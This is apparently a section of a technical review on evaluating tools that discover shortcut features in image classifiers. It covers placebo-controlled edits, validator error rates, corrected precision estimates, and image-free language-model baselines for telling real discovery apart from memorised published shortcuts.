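The simplest test is to collect new images that match the finding and measure the model's accuracy on them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, used this test to check 180 descriptions, which fifteen people had written after looking at slices from Domino, from PlaneSpot and from a baseline of randomly chosen errors. For each description, the researchers used CLIP to rank images of the class by how well they fitted the text, then kept up to 40 that actually matched. They compared the model's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images that best fitted "a photo of" the class. They counted a description as correct if the gap exceeded a threshold, such as 20 percentage points.

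People wrote more correct descriptions from the two tools' slices than from random errors. However, the number of images in a slice that matched a description didn't predict whether the description was correct. Even if 18 of the 20 images in a slice show snow, the model can still do well on most other images with snow. An evaluator therefore can't confirm a finding by checking that it fits the images the tool returned.

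Forty images give a rough estimate of the accuracy gap. If the model is right on half of them and on 70% of the 100 comparison images, the gap is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 38 points.

The test images also have to be new, because a generator that searches many phrases will find some that fit the errors by chance. BEE, for example, started from 294 candidate phrases on Waterbirds. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time whatever the picture shows, and a generator measures its accuracy on 20 images for each of 300 unrelated phrases. There is about a 95% chance that the lowest measured accuracy will be 55% or less. On new images for that phrase, the accuracy would be about 80%.

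Even a real gap on new images doesn't show which cue the model uses. LADDER, for example, found that a Waterbirds classifier did much better on waterbirds in flight than on other waterbirds. Gulls and terns are often photographed in flight, and they may be easier to recognise than ducks. Flight would then correctly describe where the model does well, but the model might not use flight as a cue. Comparing flying and standing birds of the same species would remove the effect of species, which the Waterbirds files record.

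### Generated images: firemen and a peafowl

Some shortcuts cause no errors on the available images. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, and the peafowl images are unlikely to include one with a fireman. If a classifier treats firemen as evidence of a fire truck, its validation errors won't reveal this, so a tool that describes those errors can't find the shortcut.

BEE avoids the problem by reading cues from the classifier's weights. It works in four steps.

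1. It puts a single layer of weights on top of CLIP and sets each class's weights to CLIP's embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck".
2. It trains this layer on the dataset. The weights move away from the class name towards whatever separates the classes in the training images.
3. It captions the training images, extracts phrases and discards those that name a class.
4. It scores each remaining phrase $c$ for each class $k$ by

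$$s_k(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'} \cdot M(c),$$

where $w_k$ are the trained weights of the class and $M(c)$ is CLIP's embedding of the phrase. A phrase scores high if it is much closer to this class than to the class it fits least. BEE keeps the phrases above a cut-off that it sets from the shape of the score curve.

The score can't separate words with similar embeddings. "Lifeguard" scores 0.061 for waterbirds, more than the highest-scoring phrase for landbirds ("forest floor", 0.056), possibly because the weights point towards water and CLIP places "lifeguard" near "water" and "swimming". BEE also misses anything that its captioning model doesn't mention or that CLIP's embedding doesn't preserve, so it could easily overlook a subtle pixel-level pattern.

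Păduraru and colleagues therefore tested some of the findings on new pictures. They generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt with FLUX.1-dev and checked them by hand. The classifier was the trained layer on CLIP.

| Animal pictured | Added to the prompt | Correct without it | Correct with it | Given the suspected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
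| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The peafowl result is strong because nearly all the errors go to the class that BEE predicted. In the two dog tests, more than half of the pictures received a label that was neither the dog nor the suspected class. Something else in those scenes must have contributed, such as the pasta or the dog's smaller size in the picture. The 89-point accuracy loss for the Bernese mountain dog therefore overstates how much shrimp lowers accuracy by causing "lobster" predictions.

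Generated pictures may contain artefacts that mislead a classifier. The 100% accuracy on plain peafowls shows that the generator's style alone didn't cause the errors, but it doesn't rule out artefacts that appear only in more complicated scenes. Păduraru and colleagues repeated the test with 40 pictures from ChatGPT-4o, half of them with a firefighter. Accuracy was 100% without the firefighter and 50% with one, and every error was "fire truck". They report the same outcome for news photographs but don't say how many they used. The cue is therefore real, but the measured size of its effect depends on the source of the pictures. With 20 pictures, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval from 27% to 73%, which is far above 5.3%.

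The size of the effect also depends on the model. On the same pictures of firemen and peafowls, the standard ResNet-50 was right 30.1% of the time with its original published weights and 80.1% with a newer set. The largest vision transformer in the comparison reached 99.7%. The description "relies on firemen" is close to false for the transformer, although it also learned the classes from ImageNet.

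An evaluator who repeats this test should add a third prompt, such as "police officers and a peafowl", to check how much of the loss comes from the firemen in particular rather than from people in general appearing beside the bird.

Retraining is another way to check BEE's findings. Păduraru and colleagues removed the mismatched groups from the training data, so that the shortcut predicted the class perfectly, and trained the layer with a penalty for placing the found phrases closer to one class than another. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. The same penalty with random phrases gave 46.6%, so about a quarter of the gain didn't depend on finding the right words. On CelebA, BEE's phrases gave 10.4%, random phrases 9.4% and no penalty 9.6%, so the check barely distinguished BEE's phrases from random ones.

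### The same association in a second dataset

A finding may reflect a quirk of the images the tool ran on. This is less likely if the model shows the same association on images from another source. Parent and colleagues (October 2026) used this test for SPELUNKA, which examines models that rank images by how well they fit a text.

SPELUNKA captions every image in a collection, such as photographs of faces, and extracts the things each caption mentions. It then ranks the images for a query, such as "person", and compares how often each thing appears among the top images and in the whole collection. The difference is the association. The captions contain errors, but Parent and colleagues show that these errors needn't reverse an association. If the captioning model mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, then on average

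$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an observed association is 0.6 times the true one, with the same sign. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the top images as for the rest. If the top images are sharper and easier to caption, for example, an association can appear where none exists.

Parent and colleagues measured associations that SPELUNKA had found in one collection of faces, FairFace, in another, UTKFace. Of 15 associations, 14 had the same sign in both. For example, images whose captions mentioned an Asian woman were over-represented in one model's top results by 18.7 percentage points on FairFace and 16.8 on UTKFace. The exception was "smiling" in one CLIP model, which was under-represented by 8.7 points on FairFace and over-represented by 2.0 on UTKFace.

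Getting 14 matches in sign out of 15 by chance would be very unlikely if the cases were independent, but they aren't. They come from five models and include only 12 different features, some of which overlap, such as "smiling" and "smiling woman". Matching in sign is also a weak test, because an association can nearly disappear and still match. "Shirt" fell from 6.1 points on FairFace to 0.4 on UTKFace. All 15 associations were at least 5 points on FairFace, but only eight reached 5 points with the same sign on UTKFace.

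The test covers only features that appear in both collections, so it can't rule out a finding whose feature is missing from the second. A Waterbirds classifier may still rely on bamboo even if another set of bird photographs contains none. Two collections can also share a bias. If smiling people are better lit in both, the association with smiling will transfer even though the model responds to the light.

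SPELUNKA's own check on Waterbirds provides less evidence than the transfer test. Parent and colleagues report that words such as "water", "ocean" and "trees" often appear in the test images' captions. This shows that the captions describe the backgrounds, but not that the model associates those backgrounds with a type of bird.

### Edited images and the placebo

Editing a picture tests the cue more directly than comparing different pictures, because the bird stays the same. The test still needs a placebo edit to measure the effect of everything else that editing changes. Sahoo and colleagues, for example, replace the background with another of the same type. The placebo matters more for unlisted findings, because the evaluator often picks test images that the model got wrong.

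*Peel, Don't Whack* shows what can go wrong. Its tool compares images that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong with the training images it classifies most confidently, and has a language model write hypotheses about the difference. For each class, it tests each hypothesis by removing the hypothesized feature from 100 of the most confidently classified images and adding it to 100 of the least confidently classified ones. It confirms the hypothesis if removing the feature lowers the classifier's margin, or adding it raises the margin, by clearly more than edits that should make no difference do.

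These images have extreme margins partly by chance. The forest behind a confidently classified landbird may happen to raise the margin more than most forests would, in which case almost any other background, even another forest, will lower it. For the opposite reason, almost any new background will raise a very low margin. On one Waterbirds model, swapping the background for another of the same type lowered the confident images' margins by 1.87 and raised the low-margin images' by 1.10. Swaps between land and water changed them by 8.65 and 6.95.

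The tool had originally compared each edit with a slight change in brightness and a slight blur. Both leave most of the picture as it was, so they were too weak a comparison. By this rule, the tool confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits. The paper then added same-type placebos to the comparison and ran the tests again:

| Tests | Confirmed by the original rule | Confirmed with placebos in the rule |
|---|---|---|
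| Real edits on the original models | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Edits of a cue that retraining had already addressed | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| A second, independent placebo in place of the real edit | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The second row is the most worrying for an evaluator because, without placebos, about a third of the tests were positive for a shortcut that retraining had already largely removed.

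The paper added the placebo rule after the first results, so the rule is a check on the procedure rather than a planned test. The real edits also involved strong, documented cues, so they provide little evidence about whether the stricter rule would still confirm a weak one. Choosing test images at random within the class avoids much of the problem, because their margins are not extreme. The placebo is still needed to measure the effect of the edit itself.

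An edit that supports a finding may also change more than the finding describes. For landbirds, the tool proposed "waterfront scenes", "a seaside setting", "a forested environment", "vegetation" and "bamboo", and tested all five with the same swap between land and water. The swap's success is evidence only that the background in general matters. To test "bamboo", an evaluator would have to replace bamboo forests with broadleaf forests and compare the effect with that of replacing one bamboo forest with another.

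### Edits that alter the object or don't happen

The edits above were exact because the pictures consisted of separate layers. For most datasets, an image generator has to make them, and an evaluator with thousands of edits may have another model, a validator, accept or reject each one. Suppose a share $\delta$ of accepted edits have damaged the object. The share of edits that change the classifier's answer is then

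$$\Gamma_{\text{accepted}} = (1-\delta)\,\Gamma_{\text{valid}} + \delta\,\Gamma_{\text{damaged}}.$$

*Peel, Don't Whack* measured $\delta$ on 200 images from each of several datasets. An editor that redraws the whole picture from a written instruction altered the bird or car in 75% to 81% of its edits. The validator, a model that answers questions about images, checked whether the object was unchanged and whether the edit had been made. The object was altered in 63.7% of the edits it accepted on Waterbirds and 81.4% on UrbanCars. If altering the bird changed the classifier's answer half the time and the background had no effect, the test on Waterbirds would still show a changed answer in 32% of accepted edits.

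Restricting the editor to the area outside the object almost eliminated the damage, but revealed that many edits didn't happen. On Waterbirds, the validator marked the change as made in 92.5% of cases, but only 53% of accepted edits had the intended type of background. If the remaining edits change nothing, a cue that alters 20% of answers will appear to alter about 11%. None of the three editors succeeded in adding or removing a watermark in more than 9% of attempts.

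CLIP was an even worse validator in another of the paper's experiments, where a network was trained to make edits that would change a classifier's answers and CLIP was used to reject edits that changed the object. CLIP accepted 79% of the object-altering edits on pictures of cats and dogs, and 92% on birds. In many accepted pictures, coloured stripes had replaced most of the image and the animal was gone. Since the only options were "cat" and "dog", CLIP still gave the original label a probability just above the threshold of one half. Adding options such as "an abstract pattern" and raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced the share of altered cats and dogs that CLIP accepted to 56%, but increased the share of intact ones it rejected from 15% to 36%.

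Validator errors also affect tests that retrain the model on edited images. In a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut, retraining with varied backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%. When 5% of the edits pasted in a bird of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy was only 63.4%. Such errors could make a correct finding look useless.

The evaluator should therefore check a random sample of accepted edits for both faults. If 50 edits show no damage, the true damage rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. The paper used other models for its checks on datasets without exact records of the objects, so a person would judge the 50 pictures more independently.

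### The corrected precision

With verdicts on some of the unlisted findings, the evaluator can correct the precision score. Suppose a tool returns 20 descriptions, three of which match the list. Observed precision, which counts only listed findings as correct, is 3/20 = 0.15. The evaluator draws 10 of the other 17 at random, tests them and confirms 4. The estimate for all 17 is $17 \times 0.4 = 6.8$ correct findings, so

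$$\hat{P} = \frac{3 + 17 \times \frac{4}{10}}{20} = 0.49.$$

The draw has to be random. An evaluator who tests the ten most plausible findings will probably overestimate the precision.

With ten of the 17 findings tested, the number of correct ones lies between 4, if none of the remaining seven is correct, and 11, if all seven are. Precision therefore lies between 0.35 and 0.70. An exact 95% interval for a random draw of 10 from 17 narrows this range to between 0.35 and 0.65. Testing all 17 would remove the sampling error, and with so few findings it may be worth doing.

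This interval assumes that every verdict is right. If the test confirms a share $f$ of false findings and all true ones, the share of true findings among those tested is

$$t = \frac{q - f}{1 - f},$$

where $q$ is the share it confirmed, here 0.4. With the original rule in *Peel, Don't Whack*, which confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, $f$ would be about 0.33. Then $t$ is 0.1, and the corrected precision is $(3 + 1.7)/20$, or about 0.24. The same four confirmations are worth 0.49 or 0.24 depending on whether the test included a proper placebo, so the evaluator should run some placebos through the test and report how many it confirms.

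### Why "undecided" needs its own column

So far, the six findings that the evaluator didn't confirm have counted as false, but some may be unconfirmed only because the test was too weak or couldn't be run. To call a finding refuted, the evaluator needs evidence that its effect is small. If 5 points is the smallest gap that matters, the whole 95% interval for the gap should lie below that. At an accuracy of about 80%, this takes roughly 490 images with the feature and 490 without, even when the measured gap is zero. Forty images can be enough to confirm a large gap, but they are too few to rule out a moderate one.

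Suppose that four of the six were refuted and two remain undecided:

| Listed | Confirmed | Refuted | Undecided | Not tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 20 |

The estimate of 0.49 counts the undecided findings as false. Counting them as true gives 0.66, and leaving them out gives 0.58. Leaving them out assumes that undecided findings are correct as often as decided ones, which is doubtful, since subtle cues are harder to edit and to find in new images. With a separate column for undecided findings, readers can compute each estimate and see how much they differ.

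Without the column, a tool can also appear to have filtered out its mistakes. In nine runs on three datasets, the tool in *Peel, Don't Whack* proposed 144 hypotheses. The test could not run on 55 of them, including sailboats, seagulls and branches, because they had no exact edit. It confirmed all of the other 89. The share of hypotheses that named a documented shortcut was about 18 percentage points higher among those 89 than among all 144, but this gain came entirely from dropping the untestable hypotheses, some of which may have been right.

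The clearest case is CelebA, where the tool proposed that images of blond men were among those difficult for the classifier, which matches the dataset's documented shortcut. The hypothesis passed the test on edited pictures, but the tool discarded it because an automatic check flagged 11 of 33 edits as having changed the person or the hair colour. This was a good reason to distrust the edits, but it was not evidence that the classifier ignores gender. If gender had been missing from the reference list, a table without an "undecided" column would have recorded this true finding as an error.

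## Telling discovery apart from knowledge of published shortcuts

Testing a finding on the model shows whether it is true, but not how the generator arrived at it. A generator may return "background" for a Waterbirds classifier because the misclassified gulls have forests behind them, or because it repeats published descriptions of the dataset. Both outputs get the same score, but a generator that relies on published descriptions may find nothing in a classifier whose shortcuts nobody has published.

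### How the answer gets in

A language model may be able to guess a shortcut from the class name alone. "Waterbird" contains the word "water", and a model can infer a good deal from less obvious names too. *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation* (Chegini and Feizi, 2023) describes a tool that prompts ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each ImageNet class. For "Siberian husky", the list included jungle canopies, the sky, caves and underwater scenes. CLIP then matches each misclassified husky to the background on the list that fits best, and the tool reports the most frequent matches. It can't return anything outside the list, and it assigns a background to every error, even when the background had nothing to do with the error. If prompted for uncommon backgrounds for waterbirds, ChatGPT would almost certainly list forests.

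ChatGPT also labels things as uncommon based on general knowledge, not the training images. Chegini and Feizi write that errors on the tench, a freshwater fish, mostly occur when a person is holding it, which they describe as rare in training. Yet many of ImageNet's tench photographs show an angler holding the fish, so the explanation is doubtful.

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) presents DrML, which tests a classifier with sentences instead of pictures. This works for classifiers built on CLIP because CLIP represents texts and images in the same space. For Waterbirds, DrML makes 800 sentences by filling in "a photo of a {species} in the {place}" from a vocabulary of 200 species and four places. It then measures how much each word changes the classifier's average probability for "waterbird". "Ocean" raised it by 0.31 and "lake"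 by 0.07, while "broadleaf forest" lowered it by 0.15 and "bamboo forest" by 0.19.

The four places are the scene types that Sagawa and colleagues pasted behind the birds. The vocabulary therefore consists of the birds' species and the listed attribute, so DrML could name only the documented shortcut. It could still have reported that the places didn't matter. For a gender classifier trained on face photographs, it found that no age or race term had much influence (the largest value printed is 0.02). The Waterbirds numbers are evidence that the classifier uses the ocean, but not that DrML could have produced the word "ocean" without being given it.

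A recent language model has probably been trained on some of the many papers that describe the Waterbirds shortcut. Even a specific description can come from those papers rather than from the images. The original paper mentions bamboo forests, so a model trained on it can output "bamboo" without seeing a picture.

A developer who tries several versions of a tool on Waterbirds and keeps the best one has used the reference list of known shortcuts, even if the tool never sees the list.

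### What a language model proposes without seeing a picture

*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows how much can be done with only a task description. It describes LaVMD, a method that finds candidate words.

1. It gives Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, a task description or the class names, and asks for descriptions of relevant images.
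2. It extracts keywords from the answers.
3. It trains a small network that converts CLIP's image representation into that of the classifier under test, using unlabelled images.
4. It passes sentences such as "a photo of man and blond hair" through CLIP and this network, and ranks the words by how much they increase the classifier's error.

For blond faces, the highest-ranking words included "man" and "beard", along with the less convincing "blue" and "grin". For landbirds, they included "water" and "sky". Llama 2 had proposed all of these words without seeing any images. The classifier then ranked them, so the results were not pure guesswork, but a fairly small model from 2023 could still propose the documented shortcuts for both benchmarks.

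Jiang and colleagues also compared sources of candidate words on the six-class NICO++ task. The table gives the Precision@10 that each source led to:

| Candidate words | Captions of the images | Llama 2 | Common words from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Captions did best in every row, so looking at the pictures helped. Llama 2's words did worse than Wikipedia's in two rows and better in two, although the Wikipedia words were unrelated to the task. Choosing images at random might do nearly as well. LaVMD uses 36 words per class in its main comparison, and 36 random sets of ten images would score about 0.45 if each class's test images are spread evenly over the six contexts. The score is therefore not sensitive enough to show whether the language model's knowledge helped.

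The same paper illustrates the problem with settings. In its main comparison, LaVMD scores 0.56 on NICO++, which matches the best of the four values for Llama 2 in the table. Jiang and colleagues also compared versions of the converting network by how closely its accuracy on each group matched the original classifier's. On CelebA, the average mismatch was 21.7 points with one hidden layer and 3.6 with two. The groups are defined using the gender annotation, so a developer who chooses two layers on this basis has used the documented shortcut to configure the tool.

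### A baseline that sees no images

The obvious check is to ask a language model for the shortcut and show it neither the images nor the classifier. The papers that introduced Bias-to-Text, DrML, LaVMD and SAIA (an agent described below) compare their tools with other tools or with simpler versions of themselves. None of them reports such a baseline for Waterbirds or CelebA, and none measures what a language model has memorised about these datasets. The experiment would be cheap:

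1. Use the language model that the generator uses, or the strongest one available if the generator has none.
2. Give it all the text the generator receives, but no images and no access to the classifier.
3. Ask for as many descriptions as the generator returns. Otherwise the longer list has the advantage.
4. Score both outputs with the same rule and the same judge.
5. Repeat the request about 20 times for each dataset and record how often the listed attribute appears.

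The evaluator can then vary the text to see which route matters. If the model names the shortcut when given the dataset's name but not when given only a description of the task, it has probably memorised the literature. The original class names can also reveal the dataset, because "waterbird" and "landbird" rarely occur together outside these papers. "Seabirds and waterfowl" and "all other birds" describe the same task and are harder to recognise. The labels "class A" and "class B" give the model almost no information.

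A direct test of memory is to ask the model for a detail that nobody could infer, such as the number of training images that show waterbirds on land. If it gives the correct number, 56, its own training data included information about the dataset. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, since the model may have memorized that the backgrounds are misleading but not the exact number.

### SAIA and the aprons on men

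Li and colleagues' experiments come closest to measuring how prior expectations affect a generator, because they planted some reliances in both directions. Their generator, SAIA, is an agent that runs on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It receives a classifier and the name of the object the classifier detects, such as "apron". It then writes and runs code to score images, retrieve the 15 highest-scoring ImageNet pictures, and generate or edit pictures that test its hypotheses. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the two sets' scores don't differ enough, the agent gets the results and starts another round. It stops after ten rounds at most, and usually after two to four.

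The 130 models in the test cover 18 types of reliance, including reliance on the object's colour or material, its surroundings, and the age or gender of the person using it. For 30 combinations of object and person, the planted reliance follows a stereotype. For example, an apron detector gives higher scores when the wearer is a woman, and a glasses detector when the wearer is older. Another 30 models use the same objects with the reliance reversed, so the apron detector gives higher scores for men and the glasses detector for younger people.

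The main measure is the *predictiveness score*, the share of new pictures that the classifier scores as the agent's description predicts. A language model uses the description to write prompts for 20 pictures, half of which should score high and half low. The predictiveness score rose over the rounds, and SAIA beat three simpler tools, one of which runs no experiments and only describes the pictures with the highest scores. When GPT-4 compared SAIA's description with a competitor's, it judged SAIA's closer to the truth about 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

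SAIA scored lower on the flipped models than on the stereotyped ones, whether the planted reliance was strong or mild. Li and colleagues think this is probably because the language model's existing assumptions about who wears aprons narrow the hypotheses it considers and make it too likely to confirm the familiar ones. Scores on the flipped models did improve from round to round, so the experiments corrected part of the error.

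The image generator may also be partly responsible. Li and colleagues noticed that it almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". The predictiveness score depends on generated pictures, so it could be lower on a flipped model even if the agent's description were perfect. Li and colleagues computed the score of the correct description as an upper limit for the benchmark. Comparing that limit for the stereotyped and flipped models would separate the generator's effect from that of the agent's prior beliefs, because the correct description doesn't depend on the agent.

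A further test on a tie detector that relies on men replaced "a person" in the prompts with "a man" in a chosen share of cases and "a woman" in the rest. SAIA identified the reliance at every ratio of men to women, but needed more rounds when most of the people in the pictures were men. That makes sense, since the agent can't tell that gender matters if its pictures show almost no women.

SAIA's instructions also contain hints. They list types of bias to look for, including contextual and demographic ones, and give two sample answers, one about a dog classifier that prefers white dogs and one about a surfboard classifier that prefers beaches. White objects and beach settings are among the 18 planted types. SAIA received the same instructions for the stereotyped and flipped models, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the scores for colour and setting may be somewhat too high.

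### Two cues when either is enough

Li and colleagues built ten more models with two planted cues each. Five gave a high score only when both cues were present, as in an image of a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA identified both cues in four of them. The other five gave a high score if either cue was present. SAIA found both cues in one of these, one cue in another, and neither in the remaining three.

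An agent that edits one thing at a time will have trouble with models for which either of two cues is sufficient. If it moves a wooden bench from a beach to a park, the score doesn't change, because the wood is sufficient. If it replaces the wood with metal but keeps the beach, the score doesn't change either. Each experiment makes the edited cue look irrelevant, and the agent can find the cues only by changing both at once. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent stops once it has found one attribute, but this can't explain the three models on which it found none.

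For the bench detector, SAIA concluded that the model preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". This is a sensible guess about benches, and it overlaps with the truth because park benches are often made of wood, so a lenient judge might give it half a mark. The 20% is a very rough figure because it comes from only five models (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 72%). But the difficulty probably isn't limited to planted cues, since ordinary photographs often contain several sufficient cues.

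### Making the published answer wrong

As with the flipped models, a general approach is to change the test so that a generator relying on the published answer will get it wrong.

Renaming the classes is the easiest change. A trained network's outputs are numbers, so the evaluator can call them "class A" and "class B". Bias-to-Text captions the misclassified images and doesn't use the class names, so renaming doesn't affect it. LaVMD and DrML can't run without names because they build sentences from them. For a zero-shot CLIP classifier, the names are part of the model, so changing them changes what the generator is supposed to describe.

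**Reversed correlations** test whether the generator gets the direction of the shortcut right. The evaluator trains a model on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the waterbirds appear on land. The scripts that generate the dataset make this straightforward, and Bell and colleagues used them to vary the strength of the correlation. If the model learns the reversed shortcut, it will do worse on waterbirds on water, but a generator that repeats the published failure will return "waterbirds on land". The descriptions have to be full statements, because a scorer who accepts the single word "background" can't tell these two answers apart. The evaluator also has to check again that the model relies on the background. A network pretrained on ImageNet may already associate gulls with the sea, which would work against the reversed cue.

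Reversing the shortcut in CelebA requires discarding more of the data. The training set has only 1,387 blond men, so making men 95% of the blond faces leaves room for just 73 blond women. That keeps 1,460 of the 24,267 blond faces, and a model trained on so few may fail for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

**Replaced backgrounds** keep the birds but change the shortcut. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the Waterbirds scripts and group sizes, but used streets and downtown scenes for one background type and farms and cultivated fields for the other. The shortcut makes the task about as hard as in Waterbirds, but "water" is now a wrong answer and the name "waterbird" no longer hints at the right one. However, the paper appeared in 2024, and newer language models may have been trained on it too. An evaluator who needs certainty should choose a new pair of scenes and keep it private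 until the test is over.

The evaluator can also flip a coin for each model to decide which scene goes with which class. A generator that can't tell which pairing was chosen will be right about half the time. Over ten models, the probability of guessing nine or more correctly is $11/1024$, about 1%.

Removing examples of the failure is a control for generators that learn from errors. Jiang and colleagues reduced the share of birds on mismatched backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set from 50% to 30%, 10% and finally zero. Domino's Precision@10 stayed at 1.0 at 30%, then fell to 0.95 and 0.75, as expected of a tool that needs such examples. LaVMD stayed at 0.95 throughout because it probes the classifier with text. A tool that had memorised the answer would also keep the same score, so a constant score is suspicious in any generator that is supposed to work from misclassified images.

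### When naming the shortcut is an error

The evaluator can also keep the dataset the same and change the model. If a classifier has been trained to ignore the background, a generator that names the background as the classifier's shortcut is wrong, even if its answer matches the literature.

Kim and colleagues made this comparison with Bias-to-Text. They ran it on classifiers given ordinary training and on classifiers corrected with the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues. The table gives the keywords' scores:

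| Class | Keyword | Ordinary training | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | man | 1.06 | not found |
| Waterbird | bamboo forest | 3.61 | not found |
| Waterbird | bamboo | 2.85 | not found |
| Waterbird | forest | 2.27 | 1.97 |
| Waterbird | woods | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| Landbird | seagull | 3.10 | 1.85 |
| Landbird | beach | 2.45 | 1.15 |
| Landbird | water | 1.51 | 0.67 |
| Landbird | lake | 1.25 | not found |

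On CelebA, the tool no longer returns "man" once most of the shortcut is gone. A tool that had merely memorised CelebA's bias would have returned "man" for both models. The result for the waterbird class is harder to interpret because the score for "forest" falls by only 13%.

The score compares a keyword's fit to the misclassified images with its fit to the others, which may explain this. Suppose CLIP's similarity between "forest" and a picture is $s_L$ for land backgrounds and $s_W$ for water. If $p_w$ is the share of misclassified waterbirds that are on land, and $p_c$ is the same share among correctly classified ones, the keyword's score is

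$$(p_w - p_c)(s_L - s_W).$$

The formula doesn't include the number of errors. If a classifier is right on 46% of waterbirds on land and 92% of those on water, with equal numbers of each, then $p_w$ is 0.87, $p_c$ is 0.33, and the difference is 0.54. If a correction raises the two accuracies to 88% and 99%, the difference becomes 0.45. The score of "forest" then falls by only 16%, although the error rate on land falls from 54% to 12%. A score of 1.97 is therefore compatible both with a model that still relies on the background and with one that hardly does any more.

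The disappearance of "bamboo" may likewise be due more to the number of errors than to their cause. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. At these error rates, the tool would have captions for about 72 misclassified birds before the correction and 16 after, and fewer specific words will recur in 16 captions than in 72.

Using corrected models as a control therefore requires two more measurements. The evaluator has to measure how much the corrected model still relies on the attribute, using the same reliance checks as for the original. Either the generator or the evaluator also has to report an effect size for each description, such as the accuracy gap between images that match it and images that don't. A 46-point gap for "forest" is a different finding from an 11-point gap, even though the keyword is the same and its score is nearly the same.

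With several models of each type, the evaluator can compute the share of ordinary models and the share of corrected models for which a generator names the shortcut, then subtract the second from the first. A program that always prints "background" scores 0. A generator that names the background for nine out of ten ordinary models and three out of ten corrected ones scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

### Subtracting the guesses

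An evaluator can use an image-free baseline to adjust the score for what the generator could have guessed. In an invented example, a generator names the documented shortcut for all five datasets below, and a language model that sees no images does so for four.

| Dataset | Listed shortcut | Named with images | Named without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | yes | yes |
| CelebA | gender | yes | yes |
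| MetaShift, cat or dog | indoors or outdoors | yes | yes |
| NIH chest X-rays | chest tube | yes | yes |
| ImageNet cartons | watermark | yes | no |

The raw score is 5/5 and the baseline scores 4/5, so the images can explain only one success, the watermark. Subtracting the baseline gives an adjusted score of 0.2. Dividing that by the largest possible gain over the baseline gives $(1 - 0.8)/(1 - 0.8) = 1$, which is also correct, since the generator found everything that the baseline missed. But that score depends on a single shortcut, so it's better to report the two counts than either summary.

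A single win over the baseline is weak evidence that the images helped. If they were useless, the generator and the baseline would be equally likely to win any dataset on which they disagree. The generator would need at least five wins and no losses for the probability of its result to fall below 5% ($1/32$, or about 3%). The test needs far fewer datasets when the shortcuts are hard to guess. Finding five shortcuts that the baseline misses takes about 25 datasets if it guesses 80% of them, but only six or seven if it guesses 20%.

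The comparison has to be made dataset by dataset. A generator that finds the watermark but misses the chest tube gets the same total as the baseline, four out of five, even though it found a shortcut the baseline couldn't. The adjustment also discounts the four shortcuts the baseline identified. The generator may well have worked out the Waterbirds shortcut from the pictures, but the test can't show that. The adjusted score is best read as the part of the result that prior knowledge can't explain.

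### Prior knowledge in a real audit

A developer looking for a model's failures may not care whether the tool discovered or guessed them. A radiologist who has read about chest tubes will check for them first, which is a legitimate use of prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues defend DrML's fixed vocabulary in a similar way, arguing that people can easily list the attributes that matter for a task, such as weather, traffic and pedestrians for a self-driving car, and that diagnosis is impossible without some prior knowledge.

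Chegini and Feizi's results give this some support. They used the backgrounds from ChatGPT's lists to generate extra training pictures for 40 models, and report accuracy gains of about 21% on difficult groups of images. Retraining can help even if the descriptions are partly wrong, so these gains are weak evidence that the descriptions are accurate. It is more relevant that the models tended to fail on the same pictures. The sets of misclassified images typically overlapped by more than 80% within a family of models, and by more than 40% across all 40 models. If models share failures, a shortcut documented for one is a reasonable guess for another, although some of the overlap must come from pictures that are mislabelled or difficult.

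The argument holds if somebody tests the guess on the model before reporting it. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 recognises pedestrians partly by crosswalks. Most people could have guessed both. Li and colleagues then checked them on real photographs. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. CLIP's scores for teachers were 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one, a smaller gap than on generated pictures, where they were 0.22 and 0.17. Both guesses were right, but only the measurements showed that the crosswalk was a serious problem and the classroom probably a minor one.

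Knowledge of published shortcuts helps when the model's data resemble the data behind those findings, as with a second bird classifier trained on web photographs. It is less useful, and may mislead, when the data come from an unusual source, as SAIA's lower scores on the flipped models suggest. It can't help with a shortcut that nobody expects, such as the Chinese watermark on ImageNet's cartons.

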